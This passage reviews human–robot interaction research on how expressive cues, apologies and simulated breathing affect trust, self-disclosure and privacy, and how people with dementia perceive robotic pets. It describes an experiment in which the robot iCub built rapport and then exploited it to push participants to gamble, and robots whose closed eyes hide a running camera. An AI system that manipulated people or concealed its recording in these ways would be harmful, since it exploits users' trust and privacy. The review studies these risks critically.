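In *Believing in BERT*, Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues (2016) tested whether a robot's expressive manner could make up for a mistake. Twenty-one adults of widely varying ages prepared a pretend omelette with BERT2, a robot with a humanoid upper body and a digital face, which handed them polystyrene eggs. Each person tried three "candidates" for a kitchen assistant job, which were the same robot running different programs.

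Candidate A worked silently and dropped nothing. Candidate B, also silent, dropped one egg and then tried another handover method. Candidate C made the same mistake but could talk. When the egg fell, it put on a sad face, apologised and explained that it would try another method. It also asked whether people were ready before it handed them anything. It took 50% longer to complete the task.

Fifteen people gave the job to C, six gave it to A and nobody chose B. Expression and speech clearly helped a robot that had made a mistake. The preference for C over the flawless A is less certain, since a split at least as uneven as 15 to 6 would occur by chance about 8% of the time if the two were equally popular. Trust ratings differed significantly among the three candidates (*p* = 0.006), but that overall test does not show whether people trusted C more than A.

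People may have liked C as much for the useful information it gave as for its emotion. One participant said its speech "stopped me wondering what was happening next", whereas the silent versions left people unsure when to hold out a hand. C also ended the session by asking whether it had done well and got the job. Hamacher and colleagues think some people may even have lied to avoid hurting its feelings, in which case choosing C would partly reflect politeness.

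People responded particularly well to BERT2's sad face. According to the University of Bristol, the researchers thought it reassured people that the robot "knew" it had made a mistake. However, the dropped egg and the sad face were both programmed, so the expression was no evidence that BERT2 would notice an unplanned accident. If a robot made this face only when its sensors detected a dropped object, the face would be a state-linked cue, and users could rely on the robot to notice similar accidents.

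People who chose robot C did not necessarily trust it too much, because dropping a polystyrene egg does no harm. Two of them said they would reconsider if the task were for work, so these two may have enjoyed the robot's company without expecting it to be reliable.

### Does a warmer robot seem more competent?

*What's on your mind?* (Ning, Centeio Jorge and colleagues, 2026) measured affective and cognitive trust separately. Forty people, mostly students and recent graduates, each had three conversations of four to five minutes with Navel, a social robot with an animated face. In each conversation, participants described a personal concern and drew a card, and Navel interpreted the card's symbols. Everyone received the same cards in the same order.

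For half the participants, Navel had a lively face, spoke warmly, used their name and referred to earlier topics. For the other half, it kept a neutral face, spoke in a detached tone and did not refer back to anything. The researchers asked about trust after each conversation.

| Average trust | Warm Navel | Neutral Navel | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective | 5.07 | 4.36 | 0.009 |
| Cognitive | 4.63 | 4.30 | 0.087 |

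Ning and colleagues conclude that social cues raised both affective and cognitive trust, but only the effect on affective trust was statistically significant. The difference in cognitive trust was about half a standard deviation, which would matter if it were real, but 20 people per group were too few to tell.

The researchers held Navel's competence constant and suggest that people may have recognised it more readily when the robot was friendly. But the warm version could also remember earlier conversations, which is a real ability, so any extra cognitive trust in it may have been partly deserved. The experiment cannot separate the effect of memory from the effects of the robot's face and wording, because all three changed together.

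Affective trust rose from 4.51 after the first conversation to 4.86 after the third, while cognitive trust did not change significantly. This fits the researchers' view that people judge competence early and grow close more slowly. But each round used a different card, so the third card may have produced a better conversation.

People who met the warm version of Navel were also more certain of their affective trust ratings (*p* = 0.015), though they had spent less than an hour with the robot and it followed a partly fixed script. This certainty is a concern if the trust is mistaken, because a person who feels sure that a robot cares has little reason to look for evidence that it doesn't.

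### When an expressive robot talks nonsense

Navel did not make deliberate mistakes in Ning's experiment, so the experiment cannot show how people react when a warm robot proves unreliable. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues tested this with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot, in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (*Science Robotics*, 2026). Drexel University describes the procedure in *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*.

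Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours in the laboratory. Half met a Pepper robot that made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh" as it listened. The others met a motionless Pepper that otherwise followed the same script. A hidden operator controlled both.

Each session had three rounds, and each round began with four minutes of casual talk. The participant then imagined being stranded on a desert island and chose the most useful of three items, and Pepper argued for a different one. Next, he ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's critique and could revise his ranking. Pepper made sense in the first two rounds, but in the third it made irrelevant remarks, gave illogical reasons, interrupted and asked the participant to repeat himself.

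The researchers surveyed trust after each round and used video to count how often participants changed a decision to match Pepper's suggestion. They also measured the hormone oxytocin in saliva and recorded brain activity with functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which uses a sensor on the forehead to track oxygen levels in the brain. They concentrated on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps people monitor uncertainty and broken expectations, and the medial prefrontal cortex, which helps them work out what others intend.

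Pepper's errors cut its influence on decisions by more than half, and trust fell sharply in both groups. When the expressive Pepper made errors, activity in both brain areas rose and became more closely coordinated, but the researchers did not see this pattern with the motionless robot. They interpret this to mean that people treated the expressive robot's mistakes as breaches of social rules and the motionless robot's as technical faults.

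Accounts of the study disagree about whether expressiveness made the loss of trust worse. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and further with the expressive robot. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up*, write that errors damaged both people's trust in the robot and its influence, whether or not it was expressive. They say expressiveness changed how people's brains handled the errors.

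The argument that expressive robots lose more trust when they make errors rests largely on statistical associations. Among the men who met the expressive Pepper, closer coordination between the two brain areas predicted higher oxytocin, which predicted lower trust, which predicted less influence. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and the expressive group had only about 25 people. Oxytocin rose in both groups when the robot made errors.

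Brain activity is also hard to read as a sign of suspicion, because the same kind of signal can accompany both good teamwork and an awkward conversation. Topoglu (2026), in *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions*, describes further experiments in which people worked with a robot on mental and physical tasks. In the mental tasks, prefrontal activity was higher when the robot performed well, which Topoglu interprets as engagement.

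The errors always came last in the main procedure, so tiredness could have contributed to the fall in trust. Topoglu and colleagues ran further analyses with a varied order and found small but consistent support for the oxytocin pattern. They still need to test women and other robots.

Following Pepper less often was also sensible, since the reasons it gave had stopped making sense. People noticed this despite its expressive behaviour, so the results count against the idea that such behaviour protects a robot's reputation when it fails. They do not show that it increases the damage.

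### How much trust can an apology restore?

BERT2 apologized straight after its mistake, so the egg experiment could not show how far trust had fallen before the robot tried to repair it. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) measured trust at each step. Thirty students at Virginia Tech worked with a four-legged robot with an arm, a small screen and a speaker. The robot fetched foam bricks for a wall in one task and counted the bricks left in storage in the other.

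The robot first succeeded at each task and showed a glad face. It then failed, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

| Average trust, 0 to 100 | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After success and the glad face | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the sad face and apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a short pause | 65.2 | 61.0 |

In the fetching task, trust fell by 19.5 points and then rose by 8.6, so people regained 44% of what they had lost. In the counting task, they regained 38%. The experiment cannot show that the display caused the recovery, because nobody experienced a failure without it. Some trust might have returned anyway once the first annoyance passed. The researchers also say the repair included one retry, which could have helped.

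The apology improved the robot's perceived warmth more than its perceived ability. After the robot apologized in the fetching task, ratings of its warmth rose to the high 70s, higher than before the experiment. Ratings of its competence and consistency, which had fallen to the low 50s, recovered only to the low 60s.

Even that partial recovery in trust may have been a mistake. The questionnaire asked how often the robot would behave in a given way, with "agree" meaning 61 to 80% of the time. In the fetching task, the robot had succeeded once and failed once. If people took the scale literally, their estimate was close to this 50% success rate after the failure and moved away from it after the apology. But two attempts are too few to establish the robot's true rate, and people could reasonably have given some weight to their prior expectations.

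Even with the display, people were less forgiving of repeated errors. After one failure, 90% would have given the robot another chance at a similar task, but only 63% would after two. Several of the more sceptical participants said they would prefer immediate action to an apology on a noisy, hurried construction site.

### Overtrust without an emotional display

People can also trust a robot too much when it shows no feelings. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide 26 people through a building, then staged an emergency with artificial smoke and a fire alarm. When the robot indicated a way out, all 26 followed it, although half had seen it guide people badly minutes earlier.

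In further exploratory trials, the robot pointed towards a dark room with no visible exit. Most people still did not leave by the way they had come in, which they knew was safe. Those trials are stronger evidence of overtrust than the main experiment, because people could see they had a better option.

These participants followed the robot without a sad face or a breathing chest to persuade them. They may have assumed that anyone who put an emergency robot in a building had tested it, or that the researchers would not let them come to harm. Everyone in the main experiment followed the robot, so adding emotional cues could not have increased reliance further.

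What a robot tells people can also affect whether they follow it. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) simulated an emergency with an animated crowd and found that people were more likely to follow the robot away from the crowd when it explained its directions. Following the robot helps them only if it has information that the crowd lacks. Wagner, who worked on both evacuation studies, still described a tendency to overtrust robots in the University of Notre Dame's *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (2024).

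### Separating friendliness from forgiveness

Researchers need to vary a robot's reliability as well as its cues to test whether a cue makes reliable and unreliable robots harder to tell apart.

Suppose a working robot answers nine out of ten questions correctly and a faulty one answers five. The invented figures below show how many correct answers users might expect from each.

| Possible effect of expression | Expected from the working robot | Expected from the faulty robot |
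|---|---|---|
| None (motionless robot) | 8 | 6 |
| Raises all expectations | 9 | 7 |
| Makes people forgive errors | 8 | 8 |
| Makes people notice errors more | 8 | 5 |

The effect on people's ability to distinguish the two robots is

$$\Delta = (T_{W,E} - T_{F,E}) - (T_{W,M} - T_{F,M})$$

where *T* is the number of correct answers people expect, *W* and *F* stand for working and faulty, and *E* and *M* for expressive and motionless. For a motionless robot, users expect two more correct answers from the working version than from the faulty one. If expression raises both expectations by one, Δ is 0. Users now judge the working robot correctly but overestimate the faulty one by two answers instead of one. If expression makes people forgive errors, Δ is −2, and they can no longer tell the robots apart.

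If expression makes errors more noticeable, Δ is +1, and people judge the faulty robot correctly. Some accounts of the Pepper study report a steeper loss of trust, which might therefore be useful to users. This would be undertrust only if people expected too few correct answers from the faulty robot, such as three.

Estimating Δ requires expressive and motionless versions of both a reliable and an unreliable robot. Few experiments on trust have come close.

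| Study | Did the cues vary? | Did reliability vary? | Main obstacle to measuring miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nexi and the token game (2012) | Yes, gestures | No | No measure of how the robot would play |
| NAO and the shell game (2014) | Yes, gaze and breathing | No, everyone received the same mix of help and hindrance | Switches to right and wrong answers not reported separately |
| Hamacher and colleagues (2016) | Yes, speech and expression | Yes | No expressive robot that avoided mistakes |
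| Robinette and colleagues (2016) | No emotional cues | Yes, before the emergency | No comparison with an expressive robot |
| Sawyer's eyes and arrows (2025) | Yes, including cues that misled | Only the cues became unreliable | Trust ratings not in the same units as accuracy |
| Naderi and colleagues (2025) | No, every failure led to the same apology | Yes, success and then failure | No failure without an apology |
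| Ning and colleagues (2026) | Yes, face, wording and memory together | No | No score for the quality of Navel's advice |
| Topoglu and colleagues (2026) | Yes, expressive or motionless | Yes, for both versions | No correct answers in the painting task |

The Pepper experiment is the only one here with all four combinations. It could show whether expressiveness changed the loss of trust, but not whether people trusted Pepper the right amount, because there is no correct way to rank paintings by preference. Repeating the experiment with questions that have correct answers, such as which cup hides an object, would solve this problem.

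The evidence does not show that expressive cues generally cause overtrust. They can raise affective trust, and speech and expression together can make people prefer a robot that has made a mistake. But people trusted an expressive Pepper less when it talked nonsense, and Robinette's participants overtrusted a robot that showed no emotion. The risk of overtrust is probably greatest when users cannot see the robot's errors, because they may then have only its manner to judge it by.

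Undertrust may not last if the robot improves. In an experiment in Topoglu's dissertation, people worked with robots over four consecutive days, and those who began with a faulty robot reported more rapport after switching to one that worked properly. Rapport is not the same as trust in the robot's competence, but the result suggests that the relationship can recover from a bad start.

### Trust in the wrong quality

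A person's overall trust in a robot can be about right even if they are wrong about what to trust it with. Suppose a robot is excellent at finding medicines but shares its users' conversations with advertisers. A user who thinks it is bad at finding medicines but keeps conversations private might give it a middling score for trust. That score could look reasonable, even though the user would check the robot's work too often and confide in it too freely.

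A single trust score hides this kind of mistake. Cameron, Collins and colleagues (2023) note in *The Social Triad model of Human-Robot Interaction* that the field's established model, which several meta-analyses helped to develop, covers factors concerning the human, the robot and the environment. But studies have largely examined trust in robots as a belief about capability or reliability, so averaging their results would reveal little about whether people mistakenly feel that a robot cares.

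Warmth can affect what people do even when it does not make a robot seem more capable. Cameron and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of theirs in which a robot's apologies made people more willing to use it but lowered their opinion of its capability. Similarly, people who persisted after iCub appeared to make an effort may have done so out of commitment rather than confidence in its skill. A designer who tracks only how often people use a robot could mistake either response for cognitive trust.

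Cameron and colleagues also suggest that people may be trusting the deployer, the person or organisation they hold responsible for the robot, rather than the robot itself. Many people say that qualities such as benevolence do not apply to robots, yet displays of these qualities still affect their trust. They may be treating the robot as a character and judging whoever deployed it. If so, a robot's apology is partly a message from the deployer, and it deserves trust only if the deployer intends to fix the problem.

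Laboratory results could be a poor guide to workplaces. In a university experiment, researchers promise to protect people's safety and information, and participants can leave whenever they like. Employees who meet a robot their manager chose may have none of these assurances. If they distrust the manager, the robot's friendly face may do little to make them trust it, and their suspicion may be justified even if the robot does its job perfectly.

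## Do these cues lead people to disclose more?

Someone who tells a robot a secret relies on the robot, and on everyone who can access its recordings, not to reveal it. The robot's skill at a task such as counting bricks doesn't show whether they will keep the secret. An experiment that measured self-disclosure and trust in the same people found no significant link between them, although researchers often treat self-disclosure as a sign of trust.

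### How researchers measure disclosure

The easiest measure of disclosure is the length of what participants say, in words or seconds. Some researchers also search transcripts for personal or emotional statements, or have the robot ask private questions and note who answers. Others ask participants afterwards how much they disclosed.

People can talk for longer without revealing more. Someone who says "I've stopped taking my tablets" reveals more in two seconds than they might in three minutes of describing a holiday. Answers also get longer when a robot keeps asking for more. If people gave a breathing robot answers averaging 120 words and a motionless one answers averaging 90, they may have confided more in the breathing robot, or they may have repeated themselves because they doubted that it had understood.

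The other measures of disclosure are also imperfect. A coder can recognise an emotional statement but usually can't tell whether it is true. People's own estimates of how much they disclosed depend on what they remember saying and what they consider private. Intimacy is also a poor guide to risk, because the name of a childhood pet is hardly intimate but may answer a bank's security question.

### A robot tutor that said it was lonely

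In *Tell Me More*, Martelaro, Nneji and colleagues (2016) varied the cues a robot gave. Sixty-one high school students aged 14 to 18 each spent about 14 minutes building a small electronic circuit on top of the robot, a box with a screen for a face, short arms and coloured lights. A researcher in another room triggered its spoken lines. Between steps, the robot asked five personal questions, such as whether the student ever worried about not doing well, and asked the student to say more after each one.

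The robot made vulnerable statements to about half the students. It said that its memory had been reset that morning, so its day had been "a little rough", and later that it sometimes got lonely. It told the other students facts instead, for instance that its memory module had been cleared at 9:00. The researchers varied its expressiveness separately. The expressive version frowned, smiled, nodded, moved its arms and changed colour, while the other version kept a slight smile and a steady white glow.

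| Outcome | Vulnerable or factual statements | Expressive or still |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 6.1 and 5.4 (*p* = 0.03) | No significant difference |
| Companionship (1 to 7) | 5.51 and 4.87 (*p* = 0.03) | No significant difference |
| Self-rated disclosure | No significant difference | 3.45 and 2.57 (*p* = 0.053) |
| Students who made an emotional disclosure | 16 of 31 and 9 of 30 | Not reported |

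The two measures of disclosure point to different cues. Students rated their own disclosure higher with the expressive robot, although the difference just missed statistical significance. The rating was based on two statements, that they had revealed things without intending to and that they had sometimes not controlled what they said about themselves. If the effect is real, the expressive robot made students feel less in control of what they revealed, which a designer should not count as a success.

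The transcripts instead suggest that the robot's vulnerability encouraged disclosure. Just over half the students who heard the robot's confessions said something personal and emotional, such as that they got stressed, compared with 30% of the others. This is weak evidence, since a chi-square test on these counts gives *p* = 0.09. Reactions also varied widely. After the robot said it didn't have many friends, one student replied that they didn't either, and that they sometimes talked to the voice assistant on their phone. Other students gave curt answers. Martelaro and colleagues suspect that some students found the confessions unbelievable, or too intimate from a robot they had just met.

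The trust result also warrants caution. The full ten-question questionnaire showed no significant effect. After looking at the scores, the researchers dropped seven questions on which ratings had bunched at the top, and the effect appeared in the remaining three. One of those three asked whether the robot had a warm and caring attitude, so the score partly reflects affective trust. That question also overlaps with the companionship scale, on which students rated the robot's warmth and kindness. This overlap weakens the researchers' conclusion that vulnerability increased companionship by increasing trust.

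People often respond to a personal disclosure with one of their own, and 13 students even asked the robot personal questions. But the exchange is unequal, because a person who admits to being lonely takes a risk that a robot playing a recorded line about loneliness does not.

In interviews afterwards, students who had heard the vulnerable statements often said they trusted the robot because it had no reason to judge them or gossip about them. A student who had met the expressive but factual version said that it "wasn't going on national television". The researchers had recorded and transcribed every session with the students' written consent, and they quoted that remark in a conference paper. These students were judging the robot's motives, but the people who held the recordings were the ones who could share them.

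### Talking to a person, a robot or a voice assistant

A second line of research compares different conversation partners instead of varying a single cue. In *Tell me more! Assessing interactions with social robots from speech*, Laban, George and colleagues (2020) ran three experiments in which every participant talked to another person, a humanoid robot and a voice assistant with no body. They analysed what people said and how their voices sounded, and asked people how much they thought they had disclosed. Overall, people disclosed more to the human than to either machine. Whether the partner had a body also affected how much people disclosed and the quality of their disclosures, and people were generally aware of the differences.

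Earlier results from the same line of work were less clear. *Let's talk about it!* (2020) studied disclosure of non-sensitive personal information. People believed they disclosed more to humans, but the content of what they said showed no difference between the three partners. The later experiments deserve more weight because these results were initial, but the mismatch is still a reason not to rely on people's own estimates alone.

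*Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics to a Human, a Robot* (2025), the newest analysis, examines what people talked about. It notes that earlier work had concentrated on the quantity of disclosure, expressive behaviour and emotion. It turned sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then grouped similar ones into themes. The themes did not differ significantly between the human, the robot and the disembodied agent, and people expressed themselves in similar ways to all three. These results are compatible with people saying more to a human. The similarity would also be partly expected if all three partners asked about the same everyday subjects, because the questions would then have set most of the themes.

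None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of a simulated cue, because each involves several differences at once. A person differs from a humanoid robot in intelligence, voice, face and the ability to gossip. The robot differs from a voice assistant in having a head, limbs and movement. Having a body may not increase disclosure. Martelaro and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment in which people disclosed less to a robot in the same room than to a projected robot or a computer character. They also cite an experiment that varied a robot's manner. People were more willing to disclose to a robot with a likeable voice, script and gaze, but the experiment changed these features together.

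In a later study by the group that compared the three partners, 39 people talked with Pepper over video calls ten times in five weeks. Over the sessions, they spoke for longer, found the robot's responses more comforting and reported less loneliness. Their mood was also better after the conversations than before. Every participant talked to the robot, so some of these changes might have happened with any regular conversation, or with none. Growing familiarity probably contributed to the longer answers, just as affective trust in Navel grew over three conversations.

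The people who spoke most to the robot tended to be introverted, lonely, stressed or in a low mood. Those who found its responses more comforting also spoke for longer. The researchers did not vary how comforting the responses were, so feeling comforted may have led people to talk more, or the reverse.

### Private questions from a robot with a plan

Social engineering means manipulating people into giving up information or access. In *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction*, Aroyo, Rea and colleagues (2018) tested whether the robot iCub could do this. The robot first asked people private questions of the kind a social engineer would use. It then gave them reliable clues in a treasure hunt to build trust and rapport, and finally tried to exploit that trust by urging them to gamble the money they had won.

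People disclosed sensitive information, followed iCub's suggestions and gambled. Aroyo and colleagues attribute all of this to the trust and rapport people built with the robot. The order of events fits that explanation for the gambling but not for the disclosure, since iCub asked its private questions before the treasure hunt began. People may have answered because they liked the robot on sight, felt that a laboratory was safe, or thought it rude to refuse a direct question.

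The treasure hunt experiment with iCub did not vary the robot's bodily cues or the kind of partner participants had. An experiment would have to ask half the participants the questions after the treasure hunt to show that rapport makes people disclose more. It would need a comparison with an iCub that kept its face and head still to show that a bodily cue has that effect. Participants trusted iCub partly because it gave good clues, which is evidence that it was competent but not that it would keep what they disclosed private.

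An attacker who takes over a social robot could use it to ask for personal information. In separate proof-of-concept studies of such attacks, people were willing to give the robot this information. Any affection they had built up for the robot would help the attacker.

### Eyes that close while the camera runs

The people in these experiments knew they were talking to the robot, but a household robot can also record what nobody meant to tell it. People normally judge how private they are from signals such as a closed door or someone's turned back, and adjust what they say and do.

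In *Averting Robot Eyes*, Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues (2017) asked how home robots could fit into this habit. They expect such robots to cause privacy harms, but also to provide useful services if consumers trust them. They evaluated technical ways for a robot to keep its privacy promises and avert its eyes. They also proposed honest anthropomorphism, the principle that a robot's humanlike features should not mislead people about what it is doing.

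Leong and Selinger (2019), in *Robot Eyes Wide Shut*, developed the opposite idea, dishonest anthropomorphism. They classified its basic types and the harms each can cause, drawing on boundary management theory, which deals with how people control others' access to them. *Block that metaphor* (2018), a column about a draft of their work, explains that they wanted engineers to use the taxonomy when building privacy into household robots. The column calls such a robot "a projection of its manufacturer into our personal space".

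Suppose a woman is about to undress, and the robot in her bedroom lowers its eyelids and turns its head to the wall. A person who did this would no longer see her, but the robot still might, because its camera may be in its chest or its eyelids may be only a drawing on a screen. If she then phones her doctor, the robot's microphone will pick up the call whichever way its head is pointing.

Simulated breathing is superficial state deception because it suggests something that the robot lacks, while averted or closed eyes are hidden state deception, since they conceal a capacity that it has. The two kinds can work together, because turning the eyes away reassures people only if they already believe that the robot sees through its eyes.

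In practice, a simulated cue matters if people would have acted differently had they known the truth. The students who hugged a breathing plush robot had examined it beforehand, and their hearts still responded. Someone who undresses in front of a robot whose eyes are closed would probably have left the room had she known its camera was recording, and finding out later doesn't undo the recording. Secret recording is also the deception people object to most when they judge stories about robots. If the robot's eyelid covered its only lens, the closed eye would be a state-linked cue, at least for video.

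Eyes can also make people more guarded than they need to be. *People Can Be So Fake*, an essay on humanlike interfaces and privacy, discusses Ms. Dewey, an on-screen woman who fronted a Microsoft search engine. It argues that people react to such figures as though a person were present, even though they know better, and that this reaction has almost nothing to do with what data the company collects. If so, a robot with painted eyes and no camera may lead people to hide things in their own homes, and they might still speak freely near a recording device that has no eyes.

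### Facial Rover, an installation that breathes and scans

Facial Rover, an installation by the British artists' group Blast Theory and researchers at the University of Nottingham, is a machine that breathes softly and looks closely at people's faces. Visitors to a festival in Dubai could try the prototype in November 2026. This was its first public showing, according to Somabotics, the research project behind it.

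According to Somabotics' introductory page, *Facial Rover*, the visitor settles on a lounger and holds a warm, fleshy controller that steers a camera pointed at their own face. A large screen shows each hair and pore and the fine structure of the iris, while a soft inflatable robot breathes around the visitor's neck and a friendly voice talks them through the process. *This reclining AI robot mimics human skin, breathes beside you* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the system uses the scan to create its own version of the person, and quotes someone who was surprised by "how intimate it feels".

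The breathing may have begun as a response to the visitor. Somabotics' *Press, PR & Media* describes an early prototype of an inflatable cushion that filled and emptied as the user touched it. It also describes the hand control, which used pressure from each of five fingers to move or zoom the camera.

The machine therefore collects extremely detailed images of the face, including the iris, which some security systems use to identify people. According to the introduction to the work, the AI "wants to put you at ease while it collects data." That sentence may be part of the artwork's fiction. People chose the breathing and the voice, so the AI doesn't need to want anything for them to put visitors at ease while it collects data. The introduction does not mention how long anyone keeps the images, who can see them or what visitors agree to before they lie down.

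Unlike a robot that closes its eyes but keeps filming, Facial Rover has its camera in plain view. The visitor steers the camera, and the screen shows the view from it. Visitors could still be mistaken about what happens to the images afterwards, which they cannot learn from seeing the camera. After controlling the camera for several minutes, they may even assume that they control the images too.

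The installation also isn't evidence that breathing makes people give up more data, because visitors had come to try an artwork and experienced the breathing, the voice and the warm controller together. The artists could test the effect of breathing with the same equipment by switching it on for a random half of the visitors, then asking everyone whether the researchers may store their scan. If more people in the breathing group agreed, the next step would be to check whether that group had also understood the terms less well.

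### Relief for the user, and a record for the company

Talking about their troubles can help people. Chronically ill people often feel lonely and abandoned, and telling the story of their illness to an attentive listener can ease this. A robot is available at night, doesn't tire of hearing the same story and can't be shocked. These are advantages for someone who would otherwise tell nobody, even if that person doesn't believe the robot cares.

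Morris and Williams (2026) describe practising disclosure as a necessary and recurring part of recovery for trauma survivors, but a difficult one because it brings back unpleasant memories. To get help such as housing or mental health support, survivors of domestic abuse must also tell another person what happened. Talking to a robot cannot replace that conversation, but it might be useful rehearsal.

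The same case shows how dangerous a record can be. If a survivor rehearses at home with a robot that stores conversations in an account she shares with her partner, he could learn from the recordings that she is planning to leave. The company would have made this possible even if it never read the recordings and had no wish to harm her.

The relief comes mostly from the telling, so a robot could in principle provide it while processing speech on the device and deleting it at the end of the session. But the robot then couldn't ask next week how a hospital appointment went, and some users would accept a stored history so that it could. To make that choice sensibly, they need to know what the robot stores and who can read it, which they cannot learn from its simulated breathing or sympathetic face.

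Users are also likely to misjudge whether confiding in a robot is worth the risk, because the relief is immediate and the harm may come years later or never. A robot's owner can consent to the storage of their own words, but can't consent for a sister or colleague whose troubles they describe. A company that keeps its privacy promises today may also later be sold or have its recordings stolen.

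## Who mistakes the cues for real states?

The students who hugged a breathing plush robot knew it was a machine, but a person with dementia may believe that a similar robot is a cat, perhaps only on some days. A child may know that a robot is a machine and still think it can be sad. Children and people with dementia respond in ways that suggest false beliefs, but people can respond in much the same way when they are playing, being polite or speaking figuratively.

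### How people with dementia respond to robots

For *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*, Wang, Perugia, Feng and IJsselsteijn searched six databases and selected 26 studies, published between 2014 and 2023, that described how people with dementia reacted to a robot. The studies involved 558 people and 21 robots, more than half of them animal-like. The reviewers sorted the robots' cues into four classes:

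- Physiological signs, such as breathing, a heartbeat or blinking.
- Social intentions, such as a robot cat rolling onto its back to invite play.
- Resemblance to familiar beings, such as purring, childlike gestures or a baby's cry.
- Signs of artificiality, such as hard plastic or clumsy dancing.

Signs that a robot is artificial may remind people that they are handling a machine, while the other cues may encourage them to see it as alive. The reviewers also found six patterns in people's responses.

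| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Attributing biological traits | People thought that Miro, an animal-like robot, might be sick when it was off |
| Attributing gender or age | Someone guessed that the humanoid Pepper was 11 or 12 years old |
| Attributing mental capacities | A man concluded from a robot seal's cooing and movements that it liked him |
| Assigning social roles | Someone treated the humanoid Telenoid as a student and discussed literature with it |
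| Showing empathy and care | A woman tried to undress a crying baby robot, apparently to check its diaper |
| Changing their minds about what the robot is | Someone saw a robot cat as real on some days and as a robot on others |

Most of these responses are weak evidence of a false belief, because people without dementia talk about machines the same way. One resident pitied a robot cat for having two broken legs, then added, "Good job it's not real!"

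People's behavior can be more revealing. A woman with severe dementia tried to undress the baby robot Hiro to check for a wet diaper. Unless she was playing, she probably thought the robot could wet one. Someone else interpreted Hiro's crying as hunger and said, "I can't breastfeed him."

People who thought Miro was sick correctly expected it not to respond, even though a robot cannot be sick. Such a mistake may be harmless. In another study, however, some people took a robot cat's meowing as a request, though the robot needed nothing, and became distressed when they could not meet it.

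### A cat that was real on some days

The clearest link between a robot's breathing and the belief that it is a real animal comes from a Swedish study of four people with severe dementia who interacted with a robot cat called JustoCat. One participant sometimes recognised it as a robot and sometimes took it for a real cat, depending partly on its behaviour, especially its purring and breathing.

Caregivers had introduced JustoCat as a robotic pet, not a live animal, but the participant still made the mistake. Caregivers also asked questions such as "Is it breathing?" during the sessions, which may have drawn attention to the breathing movement. The study cannot show whether the participant would have formed the same belief from the movement alone.

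The reviewers explain such changes with dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking that relies on familiar patterns (Type 1) from slow, deliberate thinking that can check a first impression (Type 2). A person who strokes warm-looking fur and feels it rise and fall gets the impression of a cat through Type 1 thinking. They may then use Type 2 thinking and remember that the cat never walks or that a nurse called it a robot.

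In people with dementia, the balance between the two kinds of thinking can vary with the situation, the day and the stage of the disease. A person may therefore form a false belief from a robot's purr that they would have corrected the day before. The theory also fits the students whose hearts sped up while they held a fast-breathing robot they knew was artificial.

The reviewers distinguish this kind of mistake from a willing suspension of disbelief. In one study, people with mild dementia knew that the robot seal Paro was a robot but chose to treat it as a real seal, and could presumably have stopped.

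Dual-process theory is a plausible explanation, but the reviewers applied it after the fact to other researchers' observations. It can also fit almost any result, because one can attribute any mistake to a failure of Type 2 thinking and any correct judgment to its success. Researchers could test it more firmly by giving people a short reasoning task each day and checking whether they called the robot real more often on days when they scored badly.

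### Did the robot or the staff create the belief?

The reviewers could not determine which cues lead to false beliefs, because a robot cat combines fur, weight, sound and movement, and the studies do not separate their effects. The evidence also comes mostly from caregivers' and researchers' observations, rather than from people with dementia explaining what they thought. A study could isolate the effect of breathing by switching it off in one cat on randomly chosen days and recording what the owner calls the cat. Choosing the days at random would also allow for the owner's good and bad days.

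Staff may have influenced people's beliefs as much as the robots did. Only seven of the 26 studies described how the robot was introduced. In four, it was clearly identified as a robot, and in two, the question was left open. In the seventh, staff and an experimenter treated the robot, Hiro, like a human baby, so the woman who checked its diaper may have been trusting the staff as well as responding to its cry.

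Thirteen studies reported how staff or researchers talked about the robot during sessions. In eight, they gave neutral or truthful explanations, and in five they kept up the illusion, for instance by saying Paro liked someone. Some did both. The reviewers suggest mentioning the robot's functions, such as the sensors in its whiskers, and going along with a mistaken belief without actively encouraging it.

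None of the 26 studies described a debriefing, in which researchers explain afterwards what participants were dealing with. The reviewers could not tell whether researchers had skipped this step or just not reported it. A single explanation might not help for long, since a person with dementia could forget it and make the same mistake again.

### Do the benefits depend on the illusion?

The main argument for accepting such mistakes is that the robots help people. Most of the studies described improvements, including better mood, less loneliness and more conversation. The reviewers suggest that false impressions may be part of why the robots are therapeutic, and that carers could accept these impressions if the benefits greatly exceed the ethical risks.

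Few studies measured these benefits. The reviewers count nine that assessed changes numerically, although they name at least ten. Only four had a statistically significant result.

| Robot and setting | People | Significant improvement |
|---|---|---|
| NAO, leading movement therapy | 9 | Signs of pleasure |
| Eva, leading sessions with music, reminiscence and word games | 9 | Delusions, agitation or aggression, and euphoria |
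| Pleo, a robot dinosaur, used with an ambient display | 9 | Alertness |
| Telenoid, which a person operated remotely | 3 | Communication |

These four studies involved 30 of the 558 people. Other studies found improvements in well-being, psychiatric symptoms and agitation that were not statistically significant. Small studies often miss real effects, so these results do not show that robots are useless. The reviewers also chose studies for their descriptions of how people reacted, so they may have excluded stronger trials of whether robots work.

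Even the significant results do not show that anyone benefited from a false belief. People who talked through Telenoid were talking to a human being. Eva's sessions included music, which might have helped without a robot. NAO led exercises as well as appearing to breathe, so the exercises might explain its result.

To justify the illusion, researchers would need to show that people who believe a robot is alive benefit more than those who know it is a machine. If someone enjoys Paro just as much knowing it is a robot, carers have no therapeutic reason to encourage the mistake.

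### Healthy older adults and a robot that showed emotion

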